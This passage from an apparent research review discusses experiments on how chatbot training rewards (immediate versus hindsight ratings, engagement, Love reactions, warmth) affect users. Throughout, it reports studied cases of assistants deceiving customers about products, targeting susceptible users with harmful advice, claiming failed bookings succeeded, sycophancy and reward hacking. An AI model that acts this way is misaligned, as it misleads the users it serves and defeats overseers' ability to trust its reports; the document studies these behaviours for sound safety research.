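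The fair comparison is with an ordinary agent after the same 1,536 steps. If that agent doesn't cheat either, the comparison is as uninformative as the auction in which nobody colluded. Likewise, a chat model that has barely changed from its starting checkpoint shouldn't get credit for avoiding new forms of manipulation. One reason to match the arms' capability, which a later section covers, is to avoid this mistake.

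The classifiers learned from examples labelled as cheating, another advantage that a chat developer may lack. MONA is meant to prevent cheating that the overseer can't recognise, and nobody can label examples of that.

### Judging a chatbot after the purchase

Approval has a different weakness when the overseer is the user. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself influences the prediction. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a model for raising people's expectations.

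Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant falsely says one of the sets is 8K, the customer may be 95% sure it is. The purchase then looks worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, although it is worth −1. If the assistant tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. The customer would therefore rate the lie higher than the truth if asked immediately, but lower if asked after delivery.

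In Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, the evaluator judges a conversation after seeing its simulated consequences. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the result, such as whether the product meets the customer's requirement. The simulation of the result needn't include the conversation, so the assistant can't improve the result by describing it more attractively, though it can still influence what the customer buys.

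The researchers trained one version of an assistant on immediate judgements and another on judgements made with hindsight. In both cases, a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, stood in for the human evaluators. With Llama 2 7B as the assistant, immediate judgements gave a satisfaction score of 0.97 and a true utility of −0.71, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Hindsight gave a lower satisfaction score, 0.41, but a higher utility, 0.18. When the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately, utility was still 0.12.

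### What happened with real customers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each of ten shopping scenarios, they randomly assigned ten people to each version. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features they couldn't see. They could ask the assistant about the feature or the price, and then chose whether to buy.

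Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while people who had bought nothing received no new information. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which served as the measure of regret. True utility was 0 for no purchase and −1 for an unsuitable one. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

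| Average result | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so an A/B test that collected only those ratings would have missed the difference. The later rating is close to what the hindsight model was trained for, so it somewhat favours that model. True utility is more convincing because it depends on what people bought and paid, not on how they felt about the assistant.

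The experiment is unusually relevant because it tested models with different training rewards on people, but it was small and artificial. Participants spent about five minutes on a purchase that involved none of their own money, for a need the researchers assigned. The assistants' answers were written in advance, so each model's answers covered only ten scenarios, however many people read them. The reported p-values, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸ for utility, come from tests that compare individual participants, so they probably overstate how certain the result is for new scenarios.

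These participants also didn't try the starting checkpoint, so the human study shows a gap between the final models but not how much of it came from one getting worse and how much from the other improving. In the simulations, utility fell during training on immediate judgements and rose during training with hindsight.

Hindsight training also allowed a different kind of misleading answer. In one simulated case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained assistant claimed that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. Liang and colleagues trace this failure to the limited information in their simulation, which covered only the chosen product. The customer would learn that the $950 model met the requirement, but not that the cheaper one did too.

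### The disagreement over hindsight

Liang and colleagues want evaluators to see consequences before judging, because predictions are easy to manipulate. Farquhar and colleagues reply that judging in hindsight gives the model an incentive to manipulate the consequences, or the evidence of them, over several steps. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they consider it safer to keep judging before the consequences are known and to deal with flattery by improving the overseer's judgement.

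Their experiments are more alike than the disagreement suggests. In the loan task, a frozen model read a summary and made a decision. In the shop, a simulated customer read the assistant's advice and made a purchase. Both rewards depended on the result, but the shop's score reflected what the customer needed, whereas the loan score rewarded the use of nationality by design. Hindsight therefore helped in the shop and did harm in the loan task.

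The practical question is therefore whether developers are more likely to misjudge a reply in advance or to mismeasure its results. The result of a reply about a television's resolution is easy to check. The result of advice about leaving a job may take years to emerge, and the user may discuss it with the same chatbot in the meantime. The model could then improve its score by persuading the user that things had turned out well.

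The shop experiment also leaves open whether customers needed hindsight or just the product specifications, which the assistant could see but the evaluator who judged immediately couldn't. Someone with the specifications would have caught the false claim about 8K resolution before anyone bought anything.

### An experiment to separate the claims

A new shop experiment could test both explanations. The experimenter would train three arms from one checkpoint, with the same customer questions and γ = 0, and vary only who scores each recommendation:

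- a customer who scores it immediately and knows only what the assistant said;
- an expert who scores it immediately and can see the product specifications;
- a customer who scores it after buying and checking the product.

The experimenter would run all three arms in two versions of the shop, producing six models. In one version, an independent laboratory tells the buyer whether the product meets the requirement. In the other, buyers have to check for themselves, and the assistant can tell them how. It could sell a buyer a 4K television and advise them to look for "Ultra HD" on the box, a label that 4K sets often carry. The buyer would find the label and give a high score.

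Real customers would then use the models, and the experimenter would calculate true utility from the specifications. If Liang and colleagues are right, customers should do better with the model trained on delayed scores than with the one trained on immediate customer scores, at least when the laboratory does the checking. If the expert's model does equally well, the benefit came from knowing the facts rather than from waiting for the consequences.

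If Farquhar and colleagues are right, letting buyers do their own checks should reduce the true utility of the model trained on delayed scores, while buyers' later ratings stay high. The expert's model shouldn't lose utility this way, because its reward never depended on those checks. If no cheating appears, the experimenter would need to confirm that the models could discover the trick before drawing any conclusion. Otherwise the result would be as ambiguous as Heath's.

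Long-horizon versions of the expert arm and the delayed-score arm would complete the two-by-two design. They would show whether the assistant learns to spread a trick over several messages that each look harmless.

The shop should also sell some products whose value can't be judged from their specifications. An expert can tell whether a treadmill folds flat, but not whether its buyer will still be using it months later. If hindsight has an advantage over an informed judgement made in advance, it is most likely to appear with these products.

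## Arms that differ in whether user engagement is rewarded

In the shop, even a hasty rating was a judgement of the advice. An engagement signal can be high whether or not the user got good advice. If a developer rewards engagement as well as helpfulness, the simplest weighted sum is

R = h + w·e

where h is the reply's helpfulness score, e is its engagement score and w is the weight on engagement.

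### Removing, lowering and capping the term

The developer removes the engagement term by setting its weight, w, to 0. Lowering w shrinks every engagement score's contribution to the reward in the same proportion. Capping replaces e with min(e, c), the smaller of the engagement score and a fixed limit c, so engagement beyond the limit adds nothing to the reward.

In this invented example, A and B are possible replies to one message, and C and D to another. Bold marks the winner of each pair.

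| Reply | Help | Engagement | w = 1, no cap | w = 1, cap of 0.3 | w = 0.2, no cap | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.9 | **1.6** | 1.0 | **0.88** | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | **1.1** | 0.86 | **0.8** |
| C | 0.75 | 0.3 | **1.05** | **1.05** | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.82** | **0.8** |

Without a restriction, A scores higher than B although it is less helpful. A cap of 0.3 cuts A's engagement score by two-thirds, so B scores higher. The cap does not affect C or D, because neither exceeds it. Below the cap, training still rewards the model as much as before for giving up a little helpfulness to gain more engagement.

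Lowering the weight to 0.2 corrects the ranking of the other pair, so that D beats C, but A still beats B because its lead in engagement is so large. A cap and a lower weight are therefore different restrictions, and an experimenter who wants to test both needs an arm for each.

With the engagement term removed, the more helpful reply scores higher in both cases. But people often like a reply because it helped them, so the developer also loses some information about what helps.

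The effect of a cap also depends on the horizon. Under a long horizon, a cap on each reply leaves an incentive to prolong the conversation, because ten replies that each reach a cap of 0.3 earn 3 in total. Capping the total for the conversation removes that incentive once the total reaches the limit. In either case, the experimenter should record how often the cap applied during training, since a cap that rarely applies restricts very little.

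### Dropping one signal strengthens the others

Suppose the full reward gives helpfulness a weight of 0.5, safety 0.2 and engagement 0.3. If the developer drops engagement and rescales the other weights to add up to 1, helpfulness rises to 0.71 and safety to 0.29. Users of the restricted model may then be better off because the developer trained it harder on helpfulness and safety, even if rewarding engagement did no harm.

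Removing the engagement reward can strengthen the training signal for helpfulness even if the other reward weights stay the same, because many training algorithms rescale each batch of rewards to a standard deviation of 1. If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, engagement scores have one of 0.3 and the two are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. After rescaling, a reply that is 0.1 more helpful gains about 0.32 in the unrestricted arm. In the restricted arm, where only helpfulness is rewarded, it gains 1, about three times as much.

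Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, avoided this in an experiment on simulated users by dividing by the same fixed number in every arm, so that a given difference in reward produced the same size of update. Any comparison of engagement weights could do the same, but the engagement scores would still compete with the other signals in only one arm.

### A control with shuffled scores

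An extra arm can show how much of the difference comes from that competition. In this arm, the training system still adds engagement scores to the reward, but first shuffles them among the replies, so a reply's engagement score no longer depends on its content.

In the example, A would get the 0.9 half the time and win 1.6 to 1.1. The other half, it would get the 0.3 and lose 1.0 to 1.7. A's reward averages 1.3 and B's averages 1.4, so training favours the more helpful reply, but with a lot of noise.

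The shuffled arm uses the same set of engagement scores as the unrestricted arm and the same weights on everything else. Comparing these two arms estimates the effect of rewarding engaging replies. Comparing the shuffled arm with one that has no engagement term estimates the effect of the noise and dilution alone.

Shuffling the scores doesn't make the finished models equally helpful, because if helpful replies also tend to be engaging, only the real scores reinforce helpfulness. It also doesn't make the models move equally far from the starting checkpoint, because random scores push in no consistent direction.

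For the control, the system should reshuffle the scores each time, because the model may learn the shuffled scores if they are shuffled once and reused on stored replies. The system should also shuffle the engagement model's predictions, not the clicks that model learns from. An engagement model trained on shuffled clicks would predict much the same score for every reply, which would remove the noise the control was meant to preserve.

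### Chai's test of reply selection

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) reports an early live test on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers left the chatbot unchanged and trained a second, smaller model to predict signs of engagement, such as whether the user would keep talking. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted engagement. The comparison group used the same chatbot without this selection.

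In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, selection made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention, the share of people still using the app after a given time, by more than 30%. The researchers tracked retention for 30 days.

Although nobody retrained the chatbot, the comparison isolates the effect of choosing replies by score fairly well. Shuffled scores would pick one of the four replies at random, which is equivalent to taking the chatbot's first reply, so the comparison group also serves as a shuffled-score control. The main exception is any delay from writing four replies, which would work against the selected version because the researchers found that added delay shortened conversations.

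The study didn't measure users' welfare. It also excluded conversations of more than 100 messages from the average length, because a few very long ones made the average unstable. On one day in October 2022, 1.2% of conversations ran to more than 500 messages and 0.1% to more than 5,000. Excluding long conversations is a reasonable statistical choice in a study of engagement, but the people in them would be especially important to a study of welfare.

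### Meta's reward for Love reactions

A later experiment at Meta varied the training reward itself. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this signal partly because users who gave hearts were more likely to still be active in their second week. They trained a model to predict how likely a reply was to receive a heart and used the prediction as a reward.

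They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and differed only in the weight on Love. In a live test, the researchers randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which answered at least a million messages.

| Version | Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
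|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Arms that differ in whether engagement is rewarded come close to the comparison an experimenter would want. The baseline arm removes the engagement term, and the moderate arm lowers its weight. Lowering the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 kept about a third of the gain in hearts with a quarter of the loss in helpfulness. That loss was measured using a reward model's scores on stored prompts, not data from people in the live test.

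Training on hearts mainly changed the model's tone. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model also learned to say goodbye, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The most heavily trained version sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to users who weren't leaving. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

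Chai's engagement reward made conversations longer, while Meta's taught the model to end them. Restricting one signal may therefore have a quite different effect from restricting the other, so an experimenter should name the specific signal in the study's claim, not just "engagement".

Han and colleagues explain the loss of helpfulness by a limited "optimization budget", in which training spent on hearts leaves less for the other goals. An arm trained on shuffled Love scores would measure this competition. If it also lost 16% of its helpfulness score, the budget would explain the loss. If it lost much less, hearts must have favoured less helpful replies. The three versions tested can't distinguish these explanations.

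The 28% gain in hearts is also small in absolute terms. From a base rate of 0.1%, it means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The p-value of 0.034 for the moderate version's smaller gain probably overstates its certainty, because the calculation treats every message as independent even though one person may send many.

Nobody measured whether users were better off. Han and colleagues found that their predictor of hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so more hearts are weak evidence of better help. As a further restriction, they suggest rewarding Love only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score, but they haven't tested this. With a threshold of 0.75, reply A from the earlier example would receive only its helpfulness score of 0.7, while reply B would still receive 1.1.

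### Tests that changed more than the reward

Two other large tests at Meta show why a commercially useful comparison may say little about a restriction.

In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisers' text. They trained it to write text that would attract clicks, as predicted by a reward model based on the past performance of Facebook ads. For ten weeks in early 2024, they randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an older model. AdLlama raised the share of views that led to a click by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. Advertisers who had it also created 18.5% more variations of their ads.

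The older model had only learned to imitate curated ads. The researchers trained AdLlama further from that model, with a reward for clicks and a penalty for long text. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of an entire extra stage of training, as does the comparison of CollabLLM with its untrained base. To isolate the effect of the click reward, the control would need the same reinforcement learning with a different reward, such as annotators' ratings of clarity.

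The researchers assigned models to advertisers, who chose which suggestions to use, but the clicks came from people who saw the ads. They didn't measure the viewers' welfare. They also didn't use purchases as an outcome, because purchases are too rare to measure precisely.

The largest series of tests appears in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed 15 versions of the underlying model and released the last eight to the public between August 2024 and April 2025. It tested each released version on randomly chosen users for seven days, comparing it with the version then in use. Seven of the eight increased engagement.

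The researchers report two measures of engagement. Breadth is the average share of the test period in which a user engaged at all, and it rose by up to 8.8%. Depth is the average amount of engagement among those who engaged, and it rose by up to 19.4%. Depth is hard to interpret because the model can change who is in the average. For example, if a new version drives away casual users, depth rises even if nobody chats more. Neither measures whether the chats benefited users.

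Each new version changed many things at once, as OpenAI's April update did, so a gain can't be attributed to the reward. One version added the ability to generate pictures without being asked, and the researchers credit this with much of that version's gain.

Nie and colleagues' final training stage, reinforcement learning, still rewarded engaging replies, even though it didn't use predictions of users' reactions directly. The researchers found those predictions too easy to exploit. For example, users tended to save their thumbs-up for the final answer rather than give it to a clarifying question, so the predictor scored long answers above questions. The main reward came instead from the preferences of paid annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The researchers also used predictions of thumbs-up clicks and continued conversations to help select training examples.

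One version of the model shows that rewarding engagement can fail to increase it. Its replies beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time according to a reward model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7% of the time according to one trained on internal conversations. With real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The researchers then kept such win rates below 65%. This limits how far training can raise the reward overall, whereas the cap in the earlier example limits the reward for a single reply.

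### When a few users reward harmful replies

These live tests all report averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained small chat models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in settings such as emotional support and travel booking. In the support setting, some simulated users rewarded replies that encouraged harmful behaviour, and the rest rewarded sound advice.

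Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage the harmful behaviour, while still giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else. To maximise this kind of reward, a single policy has to treat the two groups differently.

If the 2% lose 10 points on a 100-point wellbeing scale and nobody else is affected, the average falls by 0.2 points. A user study would easily miss that, so the experimenters also need to measure susceptible users separately.

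Tests without users may also miss the harm. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the starting checkpoint. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, but it did improve the test scores, so an experimenter who relied on them would wrongly conclude that the problem had been solved.

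Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data. This often helped, but sometimes made the harmful behaviour harder to detect. In the booking task, the assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began discouraging people from booking at all. The second model removed the examples it could detect, but the remaining thumbs-up ratings still rewarded the assistant for avoiding bad news.

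Conversations in the support setting had only one exchange, so a myopic restriction would have changed nothing. The researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps in exploratory runs, but training became unstable and the models were not much more harmful than with horizons of one or two steps.

Language models supplied all the feedback in these experiments, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected problems. The results show what training can do if a small group of real users behaves like the simulated ones, but not how common such users are.

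### Hidden and visible goals

Williams and colleagues' model received descriptions of the people it was talking to. A real chatbot often has much less information about its users. Zhang and colleagues asked what happens when some users want validation but the model can't identify them.

The researchers used an existing training environment in which the reward is a simulated user's emotional state at the end of a conversation. In its standard mix, 24.6% of the simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers trained versions of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with this share set to 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%, and kept the rest of the training recipe the same. They used three random seeds for each share except 12%, which had one.

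The researchers tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The researchers counted how often each model told a poster they weren't in the wrong without naming any fault.

The starting model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. With no validation-seekers in training, the rate stayed between 34% and 36%. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points. Asking the model to be honest reduced the increase only slightly. Across the six runs with the two larger shares of validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they explicitly asked to hear if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't.

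The models could still tell the two kinds of poster apart. Zhang and colleagues separate this ability from a general readiness to endorse with two standard measures from signal-detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of blameless posters the model endorses, F is the share of at-fault posters it endorses, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes the two groups better, and a lower c means it endorses both groups more readily. Raising the share of validation-seekers by 50 percentage points lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ slightly, by 0.12.

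The researchers then revealed each simulated user's goal to the model during training. With the same recipe, the model endorsed people who said they wanted validation in at least 96% of cases, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed at-fault posters with other stated goals less often than the starting model did. Williams and colleagues had found the same targeting, so the two studies' results probably differ because of what the model knows about its users.

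In a study with real people, if the model has little information about its users, the experimenter should look for a change in its behaviour towards all of them. If it has a memory or a user profile, its behaviour may change only towards those whose history shows what they reward. The experimenter should also report who supplied the engagement signal, because two developers who use the same reward formula with different users may train quite different models.

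The finding is well controlled but narrow. It held when models were compared at the same KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's output probabilities have moved from the starting checkpoint's. But almost all the evidence comes from one small model and one family of simulated users, and the size of the effect varied considerably between seeds. With 24.6% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters who had asked for honesty rose by 13 points in one run and 6 in another.

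### Selecting replies that change people's minds

Experiments on persuasion come closer to measuring how a model's reward affects real people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue before and after the conversation.

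The researchers compared four versions of two Llama 3.1 models. The first was trained for conversation but not for persuasion. The second was fine-tuned on the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The third generated at least twelve candidate replies and showed the participant the one that a reward model predicted would change their belief the most. The fourth combined both methods.

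Selecting replies by predicted belief change made the models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive. Fine-tuning on successful conversations added only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. For the smaller model, selection increased the average change in opinion from about 6 points to about 9. For commercial models such as GPT-4.5, it added only about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were similar to one another.

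Replies chosen for persuasion contained more factual claims, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that the training and prompting methods that moved participants' opinions further also made the models less accurate.

The experiment rewarded belief change, which isn't an engagement signal, and every version had instructions to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant. But the researchers also measured accuracy, which the reward didn't include and the engagement tests didn't measure. If Meta's test of Love reactions had also recorded whether people got correct answers, it could have shown whether the increase in Love reactions came with less accurate answers.

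### How engagement gets back into a restricted arm

A developer can set the engagement weight to zero and still train an engaging model by accident, for example through the judge that scores helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues replaced the simulated users' emotion score with a judge's general rating of the conversation. The judge wasn't given the user's goal, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. Training with 50% validation-seekers, rather than none, still raised the model's endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty. The increase was 13 points, compared with 17 under the emotion score. The conversations the judge rated included the users' reactions, and its ratings closely tracked how pleased the users were. As with approval rewards, the judge should score each reply before the user responds.

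The restricted model may also pick up engagement-seeking habits without being rewarded for them, if the stored conversations it trains on come from a product already tuned for engagement. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the replies before a reward model scored them, yet the average number of emojis rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations it trained on.

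The least visible way to reward engagement is through the choice of which version to release. Suppose a developer trains ten versions with no engagement reward, and their retention rates vary by chance around 40%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who can measure retention accurately and keeps the best version will have a rate of about 41.5%. The process as a whole therefore rewards retention even though no single training run does, and the gains can accumulate if that version becomes the starting point for the next ten.

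Companies do use engagement to select models. OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o candidate after a test in which users came back to it more often. Nie and colleagues compared two training algorithms using the same starting checkpoint and data, and adopted the one that gave 1.5% more engagement breadth. Han and colleagues propose blocking any release that their model predicts would reduce Love reactions, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. Under that rule, Love reactions would still affect which models are released even if the Love weight were set to zero.

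Picking the version with the best retention also distorts the comparison. If the developer does this in both arms, the restricted and unrestricted models become more alike, and the restriction may appear to have no effect. Doing it in only one arm introduces a confounder.

The simplest safeguard is to fix the rule for choosing a version before training, for instance by taking the final checkpoint in each arm, and to record every version the developer discards. To measure the effect of selection, an experimenter could train ten models with the engagement reward and ten without it, then release one model at random from each set and the one with the best retention in a preliminary test. Comparing the two random picks would estimate the effect of the reward, but only roughly, because there is just one from each set. Comparing the best and random picks within a set would estimate the effect of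 selection. The preliminary test should use different people from the main study, because a version that wins partly by luck will look better among the users it was tested on.

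## Changing the model's behaviour directly instead of its training objective

Few researchers outside the companies that run chatbots could train twenty models and test them on the public, because most have no production training system and no live feedback to use as a reward. But they can take a finished model, change one behaviour that they suspect a training objective produces, and randomly assign people to different versions.

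An experimenter can skip the training and directly change the model's replies, through which the training objective would affect users. This is quicker and gives the experimenter more control, but it answers a narrower question. If people become attached to a friendlier model, the experiment shows how friendliness affects them. It doesn't show whether rewarding engagement makes a model friendlier.

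### Prompts, fine-tuning and steering

The easiest way to change a behaviour is a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message, but it often changes other behaviours too. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without an instruction to put accuracy first. The instruction reduced sycophancy in all eight. In seven of them it also increased failures of "calibrated validation", which roughly means giving people the support their situation warrants, and about half of the new failures were severe. A user study based on this prompt would compare a sycophantic model with one that is both less sycophantic and colder, so its results couldn't be attributed to either difference alone.

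Users can also counteract a model's prompt during a conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through, for instance by telling the model to act more like a tool. The prompted models' scores for the intended style dropped by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. A participant who did this would in effect have switched to another arm of the experiment.

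Narrow fine-tuning trains the model further on a small set of replies that show the desired behaviour. This builds the change into the model, but may also alter its knowledge or skills.

Kirk and colleagues chose a steering vector instead, a direction that software adds to the model's internal activations while it writes.

### How a steering vector works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A steering vector v is another list of the same length. At one chosen layer, the software replaces the activations h with

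h′ = h + λv

The number λ (lambda) sets the strength. A positive λ pushes the replies towards the behaviour, a negative λ pushes them away from it, and a λ of 0 leaves the model unchanged.

To find v, the researchers collected pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and the other relationship-avoiding. They defined relationship-seeking as behaviour such as humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. For each reply, let p be its probability under the ordinary model and p₊ its probability with the vector added. Training looks for a vector that makes this difference large:

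log(p₊/p) for the seeking reply − log(p₊/p) for the avoiding reply

If adding the vector doubles the probability of the seeking reply and halves that of the avoiding reply, the difference between the two changes in log probability is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. The vector is also trained to have the opposite effect when subtracted, so that it works in both directions.

The researchers trained vectors at various layers of two Llama 3.1 models. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they chose a vector that had a strong effect and reduced coherence only slightly. Each unit of λ raised an automated relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points out of 10, a larger increase than they got by describing the same levels to GPT-4o or Claude in a prompt. When simulated users asked for another style, the strongly steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points on average.

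The unsteered model (λ = 0) was about as easy to sway as the prompted ones, so the main analysis compares models steered towards relationships with models steered away from them, rather than either with the unsteered model.

### Did the vector change only one thing?

In a calibration study before the main trial, 297 people rated conversations produced at different strengths (λ) and chatted with the model at a randomly chosen strength. Their ratings of how relationship-seeking the model was rose roughly linearly with λ, while their ratings of its coherence showed no significant trend. This matters because a model that became less coherent at high strengths could put people off for reasons unrelated to friendliness.

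The researchers also ran twelve standard benchmarks. Most scores stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's when λ was between −1 and 1, the range they then used in the trials.

Sycophancy, by contrast, rose steadily with the vector, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trials used a narrower range of λ, but their arms must still have differed in sycophancy as well as sociability. Their results therefore reflect the combined effect of both, and a model trained to be sociable without being sycophantic might affect people differently.

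### Four weeks with a steered model

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, selected to resemble the population in age, gender and race. The researchers preregistered the trial by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. They randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional matters, and half discussed UK policy. Half of the participants also had a model with a memory of their earlier conversations.

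The table gives the average difference between participants with relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) and those with relationship-avoiding models (λ below 0), on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 |
| Feeling that the model understood them | +10.34 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
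| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in perceived helpfulness runs from −1.85 to 2.29, so any average difference was probably small. Participants became more attached to the relationship-seeking models, and sadder when the conversations ended (the researchers call this separation distress), without finding them more useful. Better help is therefore unlikely to explain the attachment. The evidence would be stronger if participants had also worked on tasks with a checkable result, because people can misjudge how much a chat about their career has helped.

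The ratings for engagement and attachment peaked when friendliness was at moderate strength, around λ = 0.5, and fell again at λ = 1.

The relationship-seeking models' advantage in engagingness also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. People tired of these models, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, and warmed to the reserved ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19 per session. A test with a single conversation would have missed this change.

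Separation distress, by contrast, increased in every arm over the month, and it increased faster with relationship-seeking models. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a divergence between "liking" and "wanting", a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. When they classified individual participants by whether each measure rose or fell, they estimated that one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. That estimate is less certain than the averages because it relies on a one-sided test and a single weekly question about sadness.

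The researchers also tried to measure attachment through behaviour, by letting participants choose at the end between finishing immediately and spending unpaid time saying goodbye to the model. Overall, 44% chose to say goodbye, but the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups didn't differ significantly on average. The evidence for attachment therefore comes mostly from participants' own reports.

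### One conversation and no conversation

In a separate study, 1,506 people had one session with a model steered to one of the five strengths and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later. By then, relationship-seeking models had no detectable effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship (+1.29 points). The researchers randomised the strength within each study, so this figure and the 5.83 points from the month-long study are both experimental estimates. But they didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions, so comparing the studies gives weaker evidence that repetition caused the difference.

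A month with a relationship-seeking model brought no measurable benefit to mental health. The difference from relationship-avoiding models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (−0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a large average benefit or harm.

However, every participant in the month-long trial talked to a chatbot, so this comparison could not detect a harm common to all five strengths. Such a harm is plausible. Fortune (2026) describes a four-week experiment with 12,365 French adults. The researchers asked half of them to hold personal conversations with chatbots, while the rest went about their normal lives. The chatbot group reported that their loneliness rose. A study of two differently trained models would also miss a harm common to both unless it included people who used neither.

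### Warm models that make more mistakes

Kirk and colleagues measured how a model's friendliness affects people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied how it affects the model's answers, and used human participants only to check the ratings (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*).

The researchers took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and told GPT-4o to make the replies warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. Before this fine-tuning, the models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across four sets of questions.

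| Test | Average rise in error rate after warm fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 points |

The abstract reports an increase of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. A logistic regression across all the tests gave an increase of 7.43 points.

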